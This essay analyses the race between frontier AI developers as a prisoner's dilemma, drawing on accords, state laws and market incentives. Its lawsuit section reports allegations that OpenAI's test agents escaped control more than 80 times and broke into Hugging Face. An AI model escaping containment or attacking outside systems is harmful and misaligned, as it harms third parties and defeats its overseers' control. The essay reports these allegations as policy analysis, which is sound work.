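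*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expects from future models. Anthropic's policy uses that threshold to define "highly capable" models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged with little confidence that Mythos 5.2 itself didn't meet the threshold. Even if a later model meets it, the promised delays may never apply, because it may be hard to show that no competitor is close or that every competitor has contained the risk.

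Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a joint promise on 29 September, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. No Chinese company signed. The accord sets out four layers of checks on each company, including evaluation by outsiders and independent scrutiny by its board. President Trump described it as "morally binding". A promise without a penalty can't solve a prisoner's dilemma, since each side still gains by breaking it. But this one could still help companies that would be careful if they trusted the others to be, provided the evaluators get enough access to see who is keeping the promise.

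### The Pentagon

A customer can also punish restraint. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, which wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, cut ties with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

This looks like the top right corner of the payoff table, where the careful developer gets 1 and its rival gets 4. But OpenAI said that its agreement included similar limits, so the two companies may have differed more over who would decide and how the contract was worded than over what the military could do. The dispute also concerned permitted uses, which a developer can restrict without making its model less capable. Still, it shows how quickly a rival can take over a contract, as any developer negotiating with a large customer will know.

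Anthropic still had some dealings with the government after the break. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the September accord, which he called only "a start".

### Two readings of Chinese competition

Supporters of lighter rules often argue that safety restrictions will make the United States lose its lead over China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls this the Regulation Sacrifice argument and disputes it. The argument assumes that regulation slows developers down, that a lead gained by going faster will last, and that the lead will make the country safer. The last assumption has some support in political science, where scholars have long argued that a clearly stronger state rarely has to fight because weaker states see no point in challenging it.

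A delay can use up a large share of a developer's lead. Britain's AI Security Institute put the leading open models, many of them Chinese, four to seven months behind on hacking. The 59 days that Anthropic would have needed for its better biology classifier are about half of a four-month lead and more than a quarter of a seven-month one. But a company that postpones a release can keep training its next model, so it doesn't lose two months of progress. After Anthropic's delay in the spring of 2026, its next models still set records in September.

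Some restrictions help protect a lead over rivals. Fable 5's classifiers block attempts to train a rival model on its answers, and releasing a model later gives competitors less time to copy it. A lead would also not protect Americans from a disaster that their own companies caused.

The other reading is that American companies can cope with strict rules but are harmed by sudden ones. A bank can plan around a model that never writes exploits, but not around one that suddenly becomes unavailable, as Fable 5 did for nearly three weeks in June when the government imposed export controls. A customer in Frankfurt or Seoul might reasonably conclude that a slightly weaker Chinese model on its own machines is safer to build a business on, because nobody else can switch it off. On this reading, published rules with a notice period would protect American sales more than looser guardrails would.

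Both can be true of different customers. Hugging Face's responders turned to a Chinese model because of guardrails that had been in place for weeks. With a clear list of blocked tasks, they might have prepared another model earlier, but the guardrails would still have blocked the work.

Amodei takes a position between the two camps. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he also thinks developers have to slow down enough to handle the present stage safely, and he wants the United States to seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. If *Safety Not Guaranteed* is right about hostile laggards, the agreements and the export controls may conflict, because the controls could leave China either too far behind to gamble on catching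 up or close enough to be tempted to.

### What the law changes

A law can make cutting safety less attractive to everyone at once. If an authority discovers a shortcut with probability q and imposes a penalty P, the shortcut costs q × P on average. In the game at the start, being careful becomes the better choice when

q × P > 1.

If the authority discovers one shortcut in ten, the penalty has to exceed 10 points, which is two and a half times the best payoff in the table. Audits raise the chance of discovery, q, and fines raise the penalty, P.

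Three American states have passed laws for the largest developers. The details below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and, for the Illinois audits, from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026):

| Law | Takes effect | What developers have to do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days and respect protections for whistleblowers |
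| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Meet similar duties and, from 2028, undergo an independent audit every year |

The RAISE Act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the fine for a first violation is up to $1 million. The smallest company the act covers earns about $42 million a month. If skipping some safety work let that company release a model a month early, and the model raised revenue by 10%, the company would gain about $4 million. The fine alone wouldn't deter it, even if discovery were certain, but bad publicity and the prospect of a lawsuit might.

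None of the three laws specifies how a developer must design a model. A company can comply without filtering its training data, isolating its test machines in any particular way, reaching a set error rate with its classifiers or counting the defenders it wrongly blocks. The laws mostly require it to describe its own methods and report failures. GovAI points out that voluntary company policies served as a foundation for the California and New York laws, which helps explain why careful developers can meet them fairly easily. A duty to publish a framework also doesn't stop a company from weakening it. The month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

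This flexibility is useful because nobody yet knows which kind of data filtering works best at full scale, and a law that prescribed one in 2026 might have locked in a mistake. But flexible rules give a developer less assurance that its rivals are bearing the same burden. The Illinois audits could provide some of that assurance if the auditors check what happens inside a company as well as whether its paperwork is complete.

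California's lawsuit against OpenAI takes a different route. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating the company after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, and sued in November. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint also makes these allegations:

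- OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards when it trains and experiments with its models.
- It missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later.
- It told the public that it tested models under strict control, which was misleading.
- It admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give full details.

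No court has ruled on any of this yet. The complaint relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than AI models and don't prescribe designs either. They can still affect design because the state is asking for an injunction as well as civil penalties, and a court could order OpenAI to change how it runs tests.

If the suit succeeds, a developer that cuts safety can expect to pay for some of the harm it does to outsiders, so the 4 in the table shrinks. A company that has promised strict testing will also have more reason to keep that promise. But it could reduce the same legal risk by promising less, unless a law requires the promise.

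Amodei's essay proposes federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside the company, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control over the pace of development. The last two go well beyond the state laws. They would also bind Anthropic's competitors, which is the purpose of such a law but also gives Anthropic a commercial reason to want it.

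### Does safety sell?

If customers and employees reward safety enough, a developer gains nothing by being the only one to cut it, and the dilemma disappears. Amodei believes this pressure is strong and calls it a "Race to the Top". He writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail", and that customers sometimes have the same effect.

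This mechanism is plausible, since a few hundred researchers can make a big difference to an AI company and they have plenty of job offers. But the evidence comes from Amodei, who heads a company that markets itself on safety. He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead to stay true to its mission, which would be unnecessary if safety always helped the business.

The financial evidence is ambiguous. Basu cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, so caution clearly hasn't ruined the company. But investors may have been paying for the best models rather than for its caution. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI could withstand whatever penalty investors imposed for the break-in, if they imposed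 one.

Customers probably pay for some kinds of safety and not others. A bank will pay more for an agent that doesn't obey instructions hidden in a stranger's email, because obeying them could lose the bank money. The bank gains almost nothing from a classifier that prevents a stranger from making a virus, and may lose time when the classifier blocks a harmless question. Economists would expect a market to supply too little of this second kind of safety, because its benefits go mainly to people who aren't customers. Competition may therefore make agents more reliable but give developers little reason to build guardrails against weapons.

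### Measuring the gain from cutting safety

The answer depends on how much a developer gains by cutting safety while its rivals don't, which is the gap between 4 and 3 in the first table. Companies already have some of the data needed to estimate this. Anthropic could publish how many business customers left when Fable 5 became unavailable in June, where they went and how many came back. That loss would probably be an upper limit on the loss from delaying a release for the same length of time, because a shutdown hurts customers more by taking away something they already rely on.

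Knowing where the customers went would help to separate the two readings of Chinese competition. If most moved to other American models, the fear of losing the market to China is exaggerated. If many moved to Chinese models during the shutdown, but few had done so because of the classifiers, unpredictability did more harm than strictness. If customers left steadily in the fields where the classifiers block the most, that would support the argument for relaxing the classifiers.

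A developer could find out what safety is worth to buyers by offering new business customers the same model on randomly chosen terms. Some would get stricter blocking, some an independent audit of the model, and some a guarantee that the model won't be withdrawn suddenly, each at several prices. Their choices would show how much each protection raises or lowers what customers will pay.

Testing Amodei's claim about rivals requires a longer record. An outside researcher could note when rivals adopt each safety measure that one company introduces, and whether they first lost recruits or customers for lacking it. If rivals regularly follow within a few months, a developer that acts alone bears the extra cost only briefly. But if they follow only when a measure is cheap or a law requires it, developers will need binding rules for the expensive ones.
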